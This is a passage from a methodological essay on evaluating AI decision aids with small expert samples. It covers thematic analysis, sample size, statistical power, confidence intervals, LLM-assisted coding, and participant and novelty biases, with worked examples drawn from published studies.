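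Both arguments are reasonable, but for different kinds of claims. A count needs a rule that other people can follow, so researchers who publish counts should measure agreement between coders. An interpretation like the students' spiral of reliance needs convincing evidence and reasoning, and a kappa value would add little. Reflexive researchers still have to deal with the developer's conflict of interest, because declaring a stake in the aid does not remove the conflict. An outside colleague who looks for evidence against the theme would be a good safeguard.

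### A review of 20 published papers

Many researchers mix the forms without realising it. Braun and Clarke (2024), in *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine*, reviewed 20 papers that the journal published between 2014 and 2022 and that cited their work. All had at least one problem. Most did not discuss the theory behind the analysis, and few said much about how the researchers' own position had affected it. Many presented summaries of topics as themes. Some cited reflexive analysis but also described steps to remove researcher bias or make the coding accurate, and such steps assume that a correct coding exists.

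The review also includes good examples. One study of parents caring for a child with a life-limiting illness had a theme called "trapped inside the house", which conveys isolation in four words. Another paper explained in a short paragraph who read the transcripts, how that person coded them and how the codes became themes.

Braun and Clarke partly blame the reporting checklists COREQ and SRQR, which just over a third of the papers cited. COREQ, for example, includes items on both researcher bias, which treats the researcher's influence as a distortion, and reflexivity, which treats it as unavoidable. Braun and Clarke therefore wrote the Reflexive Thematic Analysis Reporting Guidelines (RTARG) to replace these checklists for reflexive studies. Authors and peer reviewers can use the guidelines, though not every item will apply to every study.

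The review covered the first 20 suitable papers from a search sorted by relevance, not a random sample. The papers only had to cite Braun and Clarke, not claim to use the reflexive form of thematic analysis, so some may have been following another form. The reviewers did not name most of the papers they criticised, so readers cannot check those judgements. Despite these limits, their advice that researchers should state which form they used and follow it consistently is sound.

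A recent evaluation has the same mismatch. *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (Wang, Karwankar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI4OSN, a platform that helps researchers collect social media posts, label them as relevant or not, and summarise them. Eighteen participants used it and then gave 10- to 15-minute interviews. The researchers cite Braun and Clarke's six phases, but they double-coded every transcript, settled disagreements through discussion and published a codebook. Its seven themes, such as "Platform Strengths" and "AI Trust Level", are topics that largely match the interview questions.

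The study's analysis is closer to the codebook form than to the reflexive form that its reference to the six phases suggests. The codebook form worked well here because the developers learned that some participants found it hard to write instructions for the AI and wanted to know how the available models differed, and they could act on both points without a deeper theme.

### What "9 of 12 said" means

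The AI4OSN codebook gives two counts for each theme.

| Theme | Excerpts | Participants (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Platform strengths | 66 | 11 |
| Platform limitations | 44 | 18 |
| Criteria for labelling posts | 33 | 17 |
| Concerns about AI in social media research | 32 | 16 |
| Factors influencing trust | 24 | 14 |
| Level of trust in the AI | 21 | 16 |
| General feedback | 19 | 11 |

Strengths had the most excerpts, although more people talked about limitations than about any other topic. The 11 people who talked about strengths contributed an average of six excerpts each, compared with about 2.4 each for limitations. A few enthusiastic speakers can raise an excerpt count considerably, so the number of people is usually the better figure to report.

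The other seven participants may have seen strengths without mentioning them, since what people mention depends partly on what they are asked. The interview guide included questions about difficulties and what further support people wanted, but apparently no general question about strengths, so it is unsurprising that everyone mentioned a limitation. Participants also gave the platform an average usability score of 79.7 out of 100, which does not suggest that more than a third of them found nothing to like.

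Theme names can also mislead. The "concerns" theme includes a code for having no concerns, so the 16 people counted under it may include some who had none. Similarly, the "limitations" theme includes a code for having no major issues.

Some of the counts in the text differ from those in the codebook. According to the text, 14 participants described the tool as helpful, but the codebook lists only 11 people under general feedback. The text also reports that 17 people discussed what influenced their trust (all nine experienced participants and eight of the nine novices), but the codebook lists 14. The text and codebook may use different counting rules, but the rules are not clear from the paper. Wang and colleagues use their counts only to describe this sample, not to estimate how common a view is elsewhere.

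Researchers can make counts more informative by reporting how each view came up. In an invented study, a report states that "9 of 12 experts said they check the aid's reasons". The full breakdown could be:

| How the expert came to mention checking | Experts |
|---|---|
| Raised it without prompting | 5 |
| Confirmed it when the interviewer asked | 4 |
| Denied it when the interviewer asked | 1 |
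| Did not raise it, and the interviewer did not ask | 2 |

Reporting "nine of 12" suggests that the other three experts do not check, but only one of them said so. The five unprompted remarks about checking are also stronger evidence than the four confirmations.

A point can be important even if few experts raise it. If one doctor in 12 notices that the aid confuses two units of measurement, the developers should fix the fault immediately. Braun and Clarke likewise criticise studies that select themes mainly by frequency rather than by how much they help answer the research question.

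### When to stop collecting

Many researchers justify their sample size by claiming *saturation*, the point at which further interviews produce nothing new. The idea comes from grounded theory, a method in which researchers analyse each round of data before deciding whom to interview next. Braun and Clarke note that studies often claim saturation without defining it or explaining how they established it.

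In a codebook study, researchers can at least show their evidence for saturation by reporting how many new codes each interview produced. Suppose seven interviews with senior doctors produce 9, 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0 new codes. If the researchers stopped there, they would have reached saturation only for senior doctors. An eighth interview, with a night nurse, might add four more codes, because nurses use the aid in other situations.

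Saturation also depends on how broad the codes are. If the codebook had only two codes, "likes" and "dislikes", the first doctor interviewed could give answers that fit both. With more detailed codes, new ones would keep appearing for much longer.

Braun and Clarke raise a more basic objection about reflexive analysis. They argue that because researchers construct themes by engaging with the data, rereading the same interviews can always produce a new insight, so there is no fixed set of themes to exhaust. They also reject formulas that calculate sample size from a theme's expected prevalence, since a reflexive researcher does not know the themes in advance. A formula can still help with the separate question of whether a view is likely to appear in the sample at all.

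As an alternative, they recommend *information power*, a concept Malterud and colleagues proposed in 2016. Its premise is that the more relevant information each participant provides, the fewer participants a study needs.

| | Fewer participants needed | More participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | How doctors use the aid's reasons | Everything staff think about AI |
| Participants | Kidney specialists who have used the aid | Anyone who works at the hospital |
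| Approach | Builds on an existing theory | Explores openly |
| Data | Detailed one-hour interviews | One-line comments |
| Analysis | A few cases in depth | Patterns across the whole group |
| Analyst | Experienced | New to the method |

Twelve specialists could be plenty if each talks for an hour about one feature, but 12 one-line comments about AI in general would be far too few. The hospital examples are invented, but the criteria come from Braun and Clarke.

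Information power gives no threshold, so researchers could use it to defend almost any sample size after the fact. They can guard against this by writing down their reasoning beforehand, along with a range such as 10 to 14 interviews. They should read the first few transcripts straight away. If the answers are thin, better follow-up questions may help more than extra participants.

In many expert studies, researchers stop recruiting because they have interviewed everyone who was available, and it is better to report that than to claim saturation.

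### Coding by language models

Language models can code hundreds of answers in minutes. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 with human coders on 903 answers to six open questions from a European survey of PhD students. The model and the humans each developed their own codes, then grouped them into themes.

The researchers measured agreement with the *adjusted Rand index*, which is based on whether both coders grouped each pair of answers together or both kept them apart. A value of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes, but agreement varied widely between questions. For codes, it ranged from 0.35 for the question about students' finances to 0.85 for "anything else".

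Bergmann and colleagues describe these averages as close to the human coders' consistency of 0.68, but that figure compares each person's codes with the same person's themes. Only one human coded each question, so the study cannot show whether two people would have agreed with each other more than with the model.

After finishing, the five human coders looked at the model's results. All of them, including the person who had coded the answers about finances, said the results reflected their own categories. A general impression that the model's codes look right is therefore weak evidence of agreement. Researchers who use a model should code a sample of answers themselves before they see its output, for the same reason that doctors in a two-step workflow make a first decision on their own.

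*Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (Jeldtoft and Yousef, 2026) focuses on making a model's analysis checkable. The system splits interviews into short segments and prompts a small language model to code each one and justify every code. The model then groups the codes into themes, while ordinary software records which passage led to which code and theme. The model runs on local computers, so confidential interviews need not be sent to an outside company.

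Two experts rated the codes that a model and three human coders had assigned to five segments of Danish interviews about family life between the 1950s and the 1970s. The experts did not know who had produced the codes. On a five-point scale, the model scored 3.40 for how well its codes covered the text, compared with 3.13 for the human coders. It scored 3.80 for its justifications, compared with 2.73 for theirs. Five segments are too few to show that the model is better, and a fluent justification can still be wrong.

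The themes differed more clearly. From the same 291 segments, the model produced 10 themes and a human analyst produced 19. The model's largest theme contained about a third of its coded material, while the human's largest contained about a seventh. Themes as broad as the model's can easily turn into topics. Jeldtoft and Yousef suggest that the early themes absorbed later codes because the system compares each new code with the existing themes first.

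The recorded links make some mistakes visible. For example, one of the model's themes, "Struggles in Education", includes the code "limited access to child healthcare". The theme's name and description don't reveal this mistake, but anyone who follows the links can find the code and move it.

Salgado, Kendall and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLMs in Qualitative Research* that if transcripts exceed the amount of text a chat program can process at once, it may ignore part of them without notifying the user. The same prompt can also produce different codes on different runs, even at the least random setting. They recommend saving every prompt, setting and output.

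They also report that many qualitative researchers worry about losing the human side of analysis, including reflection, interpretive judgement and an awareness of one's own position. For reflexive researchers, this is a reason to refuse automated coding altogether, because they rely on the analyst's experience to produce insight and a model would replace that part of the work. Better agreement with human coders would not answer this objection, because reflexive researchers do not treat agreement as a sign of quality. A model also has no personal history or professional stake to examine, although its training data may favour some cultural views over others. Salgado and colleagues share the concern but remain open to using models at some stages, as long as researchers make the final judgement.

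The argument for refusing to use a model is persuasive for a reflexive analysis of interviews, but less so for sorting short comments into predefined codes. In a small expert study, a model has limited practical benefit for either task. If 16 experts each explain four decisions in a few sentences, the researchers have 64 short texts, which one person can code in a day. A model is more useful after the coding, when the researchers can ask it to find answers that contradict their theme and then check each one in the original text.

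### Checking a finished analysis

| What to check | What a good report contains |
|---|---|
| Form of analysis | The form that the researchers used, with matching methods |
| Researchers | Who coded the text, what they know about the work, and whether they helped to build the aid |
| Questions | The exact wording, and whether everyone answered each question |
| Themes | A claim that could turn out to be wrong, not just a topic |
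| Negative cases | Answers that do not fit, and how they changed the theme |
| Quotations | Quotations from many participants, each with a participant number |
| Trail | At least one example that leads from the original words through a code to a theme |

Negative cases, meaning answers that contradict the report's themes, are the most revealing item on this list. If a report on 12 professionals contains none, the researchers probably did not look hard enough.

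Participant numbers let readers check claims about groups. In the AI4OSN study, Wang and colleagues attached them to most of their statements, so readers can see that the interview results sometimes describe P11 and P13 as novices, while the participant tables list both as experienced. This inconsistency weakens the study's comparisons between the two groups, which had only nine people each.

In a small study, such details can also reveal who said what. If a department has only one chief physician, a quotation labelled "chief physician, 22 years of experience" is not anonymous, and colleagues may recognise a description of an unusual patient. Researchers can use broader labels such as "senior doctor" and leave out details that do not affect the meaning. They should tell participants before the interview that colleagues might recognise them, because a doctor who learns this afterwards may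 regret criticising an aid that the hospital has already bought.

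## How much a sample of five to twenty experts can show

The AICare study's sample of 16 clinicians is normal for this kind of research. In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine (2016) examined every paper from the 2014 edition of CHI, the human-computer interaction conference where Zhu and colleagues published their work in 2026. Among the 560 user studies that reported a sample size, the most common size was 12 participants (57 studies) and the median was 18. Seventy percent of the studies had fewer than 30 participants.

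Caine points out that a common sample size is not necessarily an adequate one. Researchers can instead do a *power analysis*, which estimates how many participants they need for a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, cite a count in which only five of 519 experimental CHI papers had used a power analysis. If a hospital has too few specialists to reach the recommended number, Caine advises reporting both the recommended and the actual sample size and explaining the gap.

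### When a small sample is enough

No particular number of participants makes a study valid. Each additional person adds some information, though later ones usually add less than earlier ones. Whether a sample is too small depends on the claim it is meant to support. Reviewers sometimes reject a study simply because its sample seems too small, and Caine calls the belief that validity requires a set number of participants the "threshold myth".

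Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, go further and argue that studying a few people intensively can be better than studying many people briefly. Hermann Ebbinghaus tested only himself, over a very large number of trials, and discovered how memories fade. Research on vision often relies on two or three observers. In such studies, each person supplies enough data to test the theory alone, so each additional person is a replication.

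This defence holds only if the researchers have precise measurements and many observations per person, and make claims about how individuals behave rather than about the average of a population. If a radiologist accepts 60 of 100 wrong suggestions from an aid, the 95% confidence interval for that radiologist's over-reliance on similar cases runs from about 50% to 70%, which is useful to know. But most expert studies have few participants and show each one only two or three wrong suggestions.

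*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* argues that studies with too few participants are unlikely to add much insight, even when the population is small or testing is expensive, because they mostly miss real effects and produce some false ones. This is a strong objection to using 12 experts to test for a modest average effect, but a much weaker one to using them to find faults in a prototype, which doesn't require a significance test.

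### How precise a count from a small sample is

If nine of 12 experts agree that an aid is useful, the best estimate of agreement among similar experts is 75%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%, so the true share could be anything from a large minority to nearly everyone. The table shows how the interval changes with the number who agree and the sample size.

| Experts who agree | Share | 95% confidence interval |
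|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| 6 of 12 | 50% | 21% to 79% |
| 9 of 12 | 75% | 43% to 95% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 51% to 91% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 65% to 83% |

A unanimous result from 12 people is fairly informative. If all 12 fail to find the latest blood pressure reading, the developers can be confident that most similar users would struggle too.

Harmful errors can be fairly common even when no expert in a small sample makes one. Suppose none of 12 experts makes a harmful error with an aid. If 22% of all such experts would make one under the same conditions, the chance of seeing none among 12 would be 0.78 to the power of 12, or about 5%. The study therefore rules out rates above 22%, at a one-sided 95% level, but not a rate of 10% or 20%. Researchers would need 59 experts without a harmful error to rule out rates above 5%, and 299 to rule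 out rates above 1%.

All these intervals assume that the experts are a random sample. If the researchers recruited colleagues who already liked the project, the true figure could lie outside the interval, and recruiting more such colleagues would not help.

### Which differences a study can detect

The *power* of a study is its chance of finding a statistically significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They often express the size of an effect in standard deviations, and by convention call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Ortloff and colleagues note that these labels don't account for context, and that a small reduction in deaths may matter more than a large improvement in a usability score.

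When the same experts work with and without an aid, the relevant standard deviation measures how much the change varies between experts. If workload falls by 10 points for one expert, by 20 for another and not at all for a third, the standard deviation of the change is 10 points. The table shows what a simple paired test can detect.

| Experts | Effect needed for 80% power | Chance of detecting a medium effect (0.5) |
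|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 12 | 0.9 | 35% |
| 16 | 0.75 | 46% |
| 20 | 0.66 | 56% |

With 12 experts and a standard deviation of 10 points, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a workload reduction of about nine points from the aid. They would miss a real reduction of five points about two times in three.

A paired study with 17 people, the average for in-person experiments of this type, has about 87% power to detect a large effect. Caine gives 49%, but that figure matches a medium effect. A typical CHI experiment is therefore better at finding large effects than Caine suggests.

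Studies that compare separate groups need many more people. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) compared two ways of querying a database, with ten people using each. This gave it only 47% power to detect an effect of 0.89 standard deviations between people. Reaching 80% power would have taken about 21 people per group for that effect and 64 per group for a medium one.

Correlations are even harder to establish. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of .25 between trust and agreement among 298 people. If 12 experts produced the same correlation, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −.38 to .72, or from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. Detecting a true correlation of .25 with 80% power takes about 123 people. A study of 12 experts therefore provides almost no evidence about whether those who trust an aid more also rely on it more.

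Researchers can repeat a small study and combine the results. *Comprehension vs. Adoption* (2026) evaluated a software-engineering tool in three experiments with 21, 8 and 21 participants. For a medium effect, the two larger experiments each had about 60% power and the smallest had about 25%. A paired test on all 50 people would have more than 90% power if the effect were the same in each experiment. Three hospitals could do the same with a decision aid by agreeing on the cases, questions and training in advance.

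### Recalculating the AICare results

Zhu and colleagues published averages and *p* values but no confidence intervals. Readers can calculate the intervals from the published tables. For trust, the mean was 5.18, the standard deviation 0.78 and the number of clinicians 16:

5.18 ± 2.13 × 0.78 / √16 = 4.8 to 5.6

The multiplier 2.13 comes from the t distribution, which allows for the small sample. Zhu and colleagues report a test statistic, *F*, for the comparisons. When two conditions are compared, the square root of *F* is the difference divided by its standard error. For workload, *F* was 6.385, which has a square root of 2.53, and the difference was 5.94 points, so the standard error was 5.94 / 2.53 = 2.35. Multiplying this by 2.13 gives a margin of five points on either side. The accuracy table has no *F*, so the interval for accuracy is calculated from the *p* value.

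| Measure | Clinicians | Published result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 16 | 5.18 | 4.8 to 5.6 |
| Reduction in workload (0–100) | 16 | 5.9 points | 1 to 11 points |
| Gain in confidence (1–5) | 16 | 0.42 points | 0.1 to 0.8 points |
| Gain in accuracy | 8 | 10 percentage points | −35 to +55 percentage points |
| Extra time per case | 12 | 4 seconds | −29 to +37 seconds |
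| Time per case saved by juniors | 3 | 36 seconds | −26 to +98 seconds |

Overall average trust is the most precise of these results, but the averages for individual departments are much less certain. The interval for average trust among the three obstetricians runs from 2.2 to 6.6, so the data do not show that obstetricians trust AICare less than kidney specialists do.

The workload result is weaker than its reported *p* value of .023 implies, because that value is inconsistent with the reported effect size. Zhu and colleagues give a partial eta-squared of .182, which, with 16 people, corresponds to a *p* of about .09 and an interval from a one-point increase in workload to a 13-point reduction. They may have calculated *p* from ranks, as they say they did when data were not normally distributed, but the effect size from the original scores. The gain in confidence remains significant under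 the same check, with a *p* of about .04.

The accuracy figures have a similar problem, because they are compatible with a serious loss of accuracy as well as a large gain. The published standard deviations are too small to produce an interval quite as wide as −35 to +55. If the clinicians' scores with and without the aid were unrelated, the interval would be about −20 to +40, which would still include both possibilities.

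### Why "not significant" does not mean "unchanged"

The non-significant result does not show that AICare left accuracy unchanged, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as "maintained accuracy" and say that AICare reduced workload "without compromising diagnostic accuracy". The data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a harmful one. With only eight clinicians, the study would probably have missed even a ten-point drop in accuracy.

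To show that an aid does not meaningfully reduce accuracy, researchers need a *non-inferiority* test. Before the study, they decide how large a loss they would accept, for example five percentage points. They can then rule out a larger loss only if the whole confidence interval for the change in accuracy lies above −5, and AICare's interval extends far below that.

To have an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point loss in accuracy, a study would need about 400 clinicians, each judging five cases with the aid and five without. This assumes that the aid truly has no effect on accuracy, and that clinicians' scores with and without it are unrelated and vary as much as in the AICare study. Fewer clinicians would be enough if each judged more cases. A small study should instead report the interval for the aid's effect on accuracy and say that the effect is unknown.

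### Why significant results tend to be exaggerated

A significant result from a small study is likely to overstate the effect. Suppose an aid truly reduces workload by three points and the change has a standard deviation of 10 points. In a study of 12 experts, the observed reduction has to reach about 6.4 points to be significant. Only about 15% of such studies would find a significant difference, and their average estimate would be about eight points. If journals published only these studies, readers would think the aid was almost three times as helpful as it is.

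Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this the *exaggeration ratio*:

exaggeration ratio = average size of significant estimates / size of the true effect

At 80% power, statistically significant results overstate the true effect by a factor of only 1.12 on average, but this factor rises quickly once power falls below 50%. Gelman and Carlin's example is a published study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle (p = .035). Political opinions rarely change that much during a campaign, so they considered two points a generous estimate of the true difference. If it were two points, the study's power would be 6%. A significant result would be 9.7 times too large on average and would point in the wrong direction 24% of the time.

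AICare's reduction in workload may also be exaggerated, because the observed 5.9 points are only slightly above the five needed for significance. The true reduction could be that large, but a smaller one would be unsurprising.

Exaggerated estimates can also make later studies too small. *Bloom* (2025), an evaluation of a language-model tool for changing health behaviour, reports that 80% power requires 15 people for an effect size of 0.8 and 90 for an effect size of 0.3, figures that match a paired test. In the workload example, researchers who relied on the eight-point estimate would recruit 15 experts for their next study, but the true three-point effect requires 90. Gelman and Carlin therefore recommend basing the expected effect on outside evidence and trying several plausible values.

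Published pilot studies are often too vague to provide such evidence. *What Do We Mean by "Pilot Study"* (Ticona, Liaqat and Anastasopoulos, 2026) examined 904 CHI papers that mentioned a pilot study and found that only 22% gave detailed results. That percentage is approximate because a language model classified the papers, and the researchers found many errors when they checked related labels.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* criticizes Gelman and Carlin's method. It accepts that selecting significant results inflates effects but recommends simpler tools, such as the *critical effect size*, the smallest observed effect that would be significant. For 12 people in a paired test, this is 0.64 standard deviations. *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"* (Lakens, 2025), by one of the same critics, notes that Gelman rarely uses the exaggeration ratio in practice. Gelman replies there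 that he rarely selects results by significance but still recommends the calculation to people who do. For a small expert study, the critical effect size is easier to report and leads to the same conclusion, that any significant estimate will be too large if a true effect of more than 0.64 is implausible.

### What many subgroup tests do

The AICare tables compare the two conditions separately for each department and for senior and junior clinicians, giving 16 subgroup comparisons across time, accuracy, workload and confidence. The two significant results were a reduction in juniors' workload (p = .028) and a rise in seniors' confidence (p = .035).

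If AICare had no effect on anyone and the 16 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. The chance of two or more would be 19%. The real tests overlap because the same people appear in several groups, so these figures are only a guide. Neither result would pass a common correction that divides .05 by the number of tests, which would require *p* to be below .003.

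Workload fell by 5.8 points among junior clinicians and 6.0 among seniors, yet Zhu and colleagues say that the reduction was "particularly pronounced among junior clinicians". The juniors' reduction was statistically significant because their changes were more consistent, while the seniors' was not significant (p = .306). Confidence rose by 0.69 points among juniors and 0.22 among seniors, but only the seniors' increase was significant. To claim that two groups respond differently, researchers have to compare the changes directly instead of comparing their *p* values.

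In a small study, it is best to choose one or two main comparisons in advance and present all others as ideas for later research. The report should list every comparison, because readers cannot judge two significant results without knowing whether the researchers ran two tests or 16.

### Why 12 experts and ten cases are not 120 observations

In the invented study from the section on reliance, 12 experts judged ten cases each, which gave 120 decisions. These decisions are not independent observations, because a cautious expert will tend to reject advice on every case, and a deceptive case will tend to mislead every expert.

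The loss of information depends on how much of the variation comes from each source. Suppose 10% comes from differences between experts, 20% from differences between cases and the remaining 70% from everything else. When every expert judges every case, the uncertainty in the average is proportional to

0.10 / number of experts + 0.20 / number of cases + 0.70 / number of decisions

For 12 experts and ten cases this is 0.034, so the 120 decisions give the same uncertainty as about 29 independent ones (1 / 0.034).

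Over-reliance is harder to estimate, because the aid was wrong on only two of the ten cases. The experts accepted its wrong advice in 14 of 24 decisions, a rate of 58%. If those decisions were independent, a simple interval would run from about 39% to 78%. But they share experts and cases, so they carry about as much information as seven independent decisions, and the interval widens to roughly 20% to 95%.

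Recruiting more experts would barely help. Even 1,000 experts judging the same two cases would provide only about as much evidence about over-reliance in general as ten independent observations, because those two errors might be unusually easy to miss. Using more cases would help more. If each of the 12 experts saw two errors that no other expert saw, their 24 decisions would provide about as much evidence as 22 independent ones, with no extra clinical time.

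A *mixed model* takes these dependencies into account. For right and wrong decisions, a simple version is

log-odds of a right decision = overall level + effect of the aid + expert's skill + ease of the case

Log-odds express a probability on a scale where effects can be added. The model estimates how much experts vary in skill and cases vary in ease, and widens the interval for the aid's effect accordingly. A fuller version also allows the aid's effect to differ between experts. But with 12 experts and ten cases, the estimates of this variation are imprecise, and a complicated model may not give a stable answer.

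A simpler alternative is to calculate one accuracy score per expert and compare the scores. This accounts for differences between experts but not between cases, so the conclusion applies only to the cases in the study.

### How radiologists test new tools

Radiology has a standard design for this problem, the *multi-reader, multi-case study*. Several radiologists, the readers, interpret images from many patients using each of two methods. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, researchers show the images in random order and often wait at least a month before a reader sees the same patient's images again. *G4 & the balanced metric family* reports that the FDA often recommends the design for new technology.

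Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, explain that the analysis depends on whom the conclusion is about. Researchers usually want it to apply to other readers and patients, so they must allow for variation in both. For such an analysis, Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers and preferably more. With fewer, they advise limiting the conclusion to the readers in the study. By this standard, the guardianship study's results apply only to its two forensic specialists.

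Hillis and Schartz illustrate their calculation with a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two types of scan from 114 patients. Accuracy, measured as the probability of ranking a patient with a tear above one without, was 0.941 for one type of scan and 0.897 for the other, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = .052). A similar study would need six radiologists and 170 patients, or five radiologists and 213 patients, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05. With three radiologists, even 2,000 patients would not be enough.

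A handful of experts can support a general claim about accuracy if they judge hundreds of cases and differ little from one another. This is feasible for radiologists, who can often read an image quickly. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* describes a test of an AI aid with 17 radiologists and 500 cases, half of them cancers. A kidney specialist who needs four minutes per patient would take more than 11 hours to judge 170 patients once, and twice as long to judge them both with and without an aid.

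### What Bayesian analysis adds

In a Bayesian analysis, researchers specify a *prior*, a description of what they consider plausible before the study, and update it with the data. They can then estimate how likely it is that most experts find the aid useful, which a *p* value does not show. Ortloff and colleagues report that several researchers have urged the CHI community to adopt Bayesian methods, but that most papers still use significance tests.

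With 12 experts, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. The table compares the results under three priors when nine of the 12 agree that an aid is useful.

| Prior | Estimated share who agree | 95% range | Probability that most experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every share equally likely | 71% | 46% to 91% | 95% |
| Sceptical, equivalent to 10 of 20 earlier experts agreeing | 59% | 42% to 75% | 86% |
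| Enthusiastic, equivalent to 16 of 20 earlier experts agreeing | 78% | 63% to 90% | Over 99% |

The sceptical and enthusiastic priors each count as much as 20 experts, so either one outweighs the 12 who took part. A developer could make the aid look better by choosing the enthusiastic prior.

A prior is reasonable if it comes from relevant evidence. If 20 similar specialists have already tested almost the same aid, ignoring their results would waste information. But earlier results may be exaggerated, and opinions from another hospital or about another version should count for less. Researchers should choose the prior before they see the data, explain where it came from and also show the results under a more sceptical prior. If the conclusion changes with the prior, the data are too weak to settle the question.

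A Bayesian *multilevel* model can also make subgroup results more sensible by pulling the estimates for small groups towards the overall average, so three unusually sceptical obstetricians would not produce an extreme estimate for all obstetricians. In his reply to Lakens, Gelman says multiple comparisons are less of a concern with such models. But these models cannot supply missing information, and with only three obstetricians, the estimate for that group would come mostly from the other departments' data.

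### Finding views and faults

Small samples are much better at discovering that a view exists than at measuring how common it is. If a share *p* of experts hold a view, the chance that at least one of *n* experts mentions it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of experts who hold the view | 5 experts | 12 experts | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 93% | 99% |
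| 10% | 41% | 72% | 88% |
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 64% |

Twelve interviews will probably reveal an objection shared by one expert in five, but they are more likely than not to miss one shared by one in 20. Researchers would need to interview 59 experts to have a 95% chance of hearing the rarer objection.

The formula assumes that researchers choose experts at random and that everyone who holds the view says so. An expert may keep quiet about an objection if the person asking built the aid. If only half of those with an objection mention it, an objection held by 20% of experts is as hard to find as one held by 10% would otherwise be, and the chance of hearing it from at least one of 12 experts falls from 93% to 72%. Better questions can therefore help as much as more participants.

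The same calculation applies to faults in the aid. One report of a fault is enough to justify repairing it, as when the chief physician in Xuzhou pointed out the false mention of digestive disease.

Her remark does not show how many other clinicians would notice the mistake. If one expert in 12 reports a problem, the 95% interval for the share of similar experts who would report it runs from 0.2% to 38%. Developers can search the aid's saved outputs for similar contradictions to find out how often the fault occurs. To learn how often clinicians overlook it, developers would have to show cases containing the fault to many more clinicians.

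## Whether the findings hold for other professionals and daily work

A larger sample does not remove an influence that biases most participants in the same direction, such as a wish to please the researcher. Reviewing ten old records during an hour with a researcher also differs from working a night shift.

### Who agrees to take part

Developers often recruit people they know, as the AICare team did, and sceptical colleagues may decline. Suppose researchers invite all 20 specialists in a department. Twelve take part, and nine of them (75%) say they trust the aid. Depending on the views of the eight who stayed away, the share of the whole department that trusts it could be anywhere from 45% (nine of 20) to 85% (17 of 20). Researchers can narrow this range by putting a single question about the aid to those who decline.

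Readers can work out such a range only if they know how many people the researchers invited. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) report that they approached 31 clinicians and interviewed 22. Five of the others had no time and four did not reply. The interviewers did not know the participants beforehand, but first contacted them through people at each institution, who may have suggested colleagues interested in AI.

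### Wanting to please the researcher

Participants may praise an aid because they think the researcher hopes they will. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured this effect in interviews with 450 men in Bangalore, of whom 250 were rickshaw drivers and 200 were university students. The interviewer showed each man a short music video on two identical phones and said that one phone used her new video player. In the first experiment, 200 men watched the same video twice. Of these, 103 preferred the interviewer's version, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference.

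In the second experiment, the researchers made one video visibly worse by lowering its resolution and halving its frame rate. The table shows how many of the 50 men in each group preferred the worse video.

| | Interviewer linked to neither video | Local interviewer linked to the worse one | Foreign interviewer linked to the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 4 | 18 | 27 |
| Students | 1 | Not tested | 10 |

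The foreign interviewer needed a translator to talk to the drivers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of her status from the effect of having a second person present.

Participants also gave convincing reasons. One student who had watched two identical videos praised the interviewer's player for its "better frame rate". Dell and colleagues conclude that many participants sincerely believed the interviewer's version was better. A detailed compliment in an interview is therefore weak evidence that an aid is good.

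Doctors probably resemble the students more than the drivers, because their social status is close to the researcher's. But a junior doctor whose chief physician helped to build the aid may feel more pressure than a student stopped on campus. Researchers can reduce this pressure by using an interviewer with no stake in the aid and by introducing the aid and the comparison tool as two equal candidates. Dell and colleagues recommend asking for facts rather than opinions. Doctors are less likely to answer out of politeness when asked "Which values did you look up for this patient?" than when asked "Did you find the aid helpful?"

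### Novelty, observation and the missing patient

People can also favour a tool because it seems new. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026), 48 people compared pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in their label, "old" or "new", and in details such as colour. Up to 77% of participants preferred the version labelled "new", and ratings of the "new" search engine were up to 7.1% higher. Performance changed less, although people missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse. In the AICare study, clinicians compared an interactive aid with a static summary, so they could easily guess which one was new.

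Being watched may make experts more careful than usual. Dell and colleagues cite a field trial in which participants changed how they used a system, partly to give the researchers good data. An expert who knows a study is about trust in AI may check every chart, and the study would then underestimate over-reliance.

Experts face no consequences when they judge old records, so they may accept advice carelessly, or reject it more readily than they would if they had to defend the decision later. Because this could raise or lower reliance, researchers cannot simply adjust their results for it.

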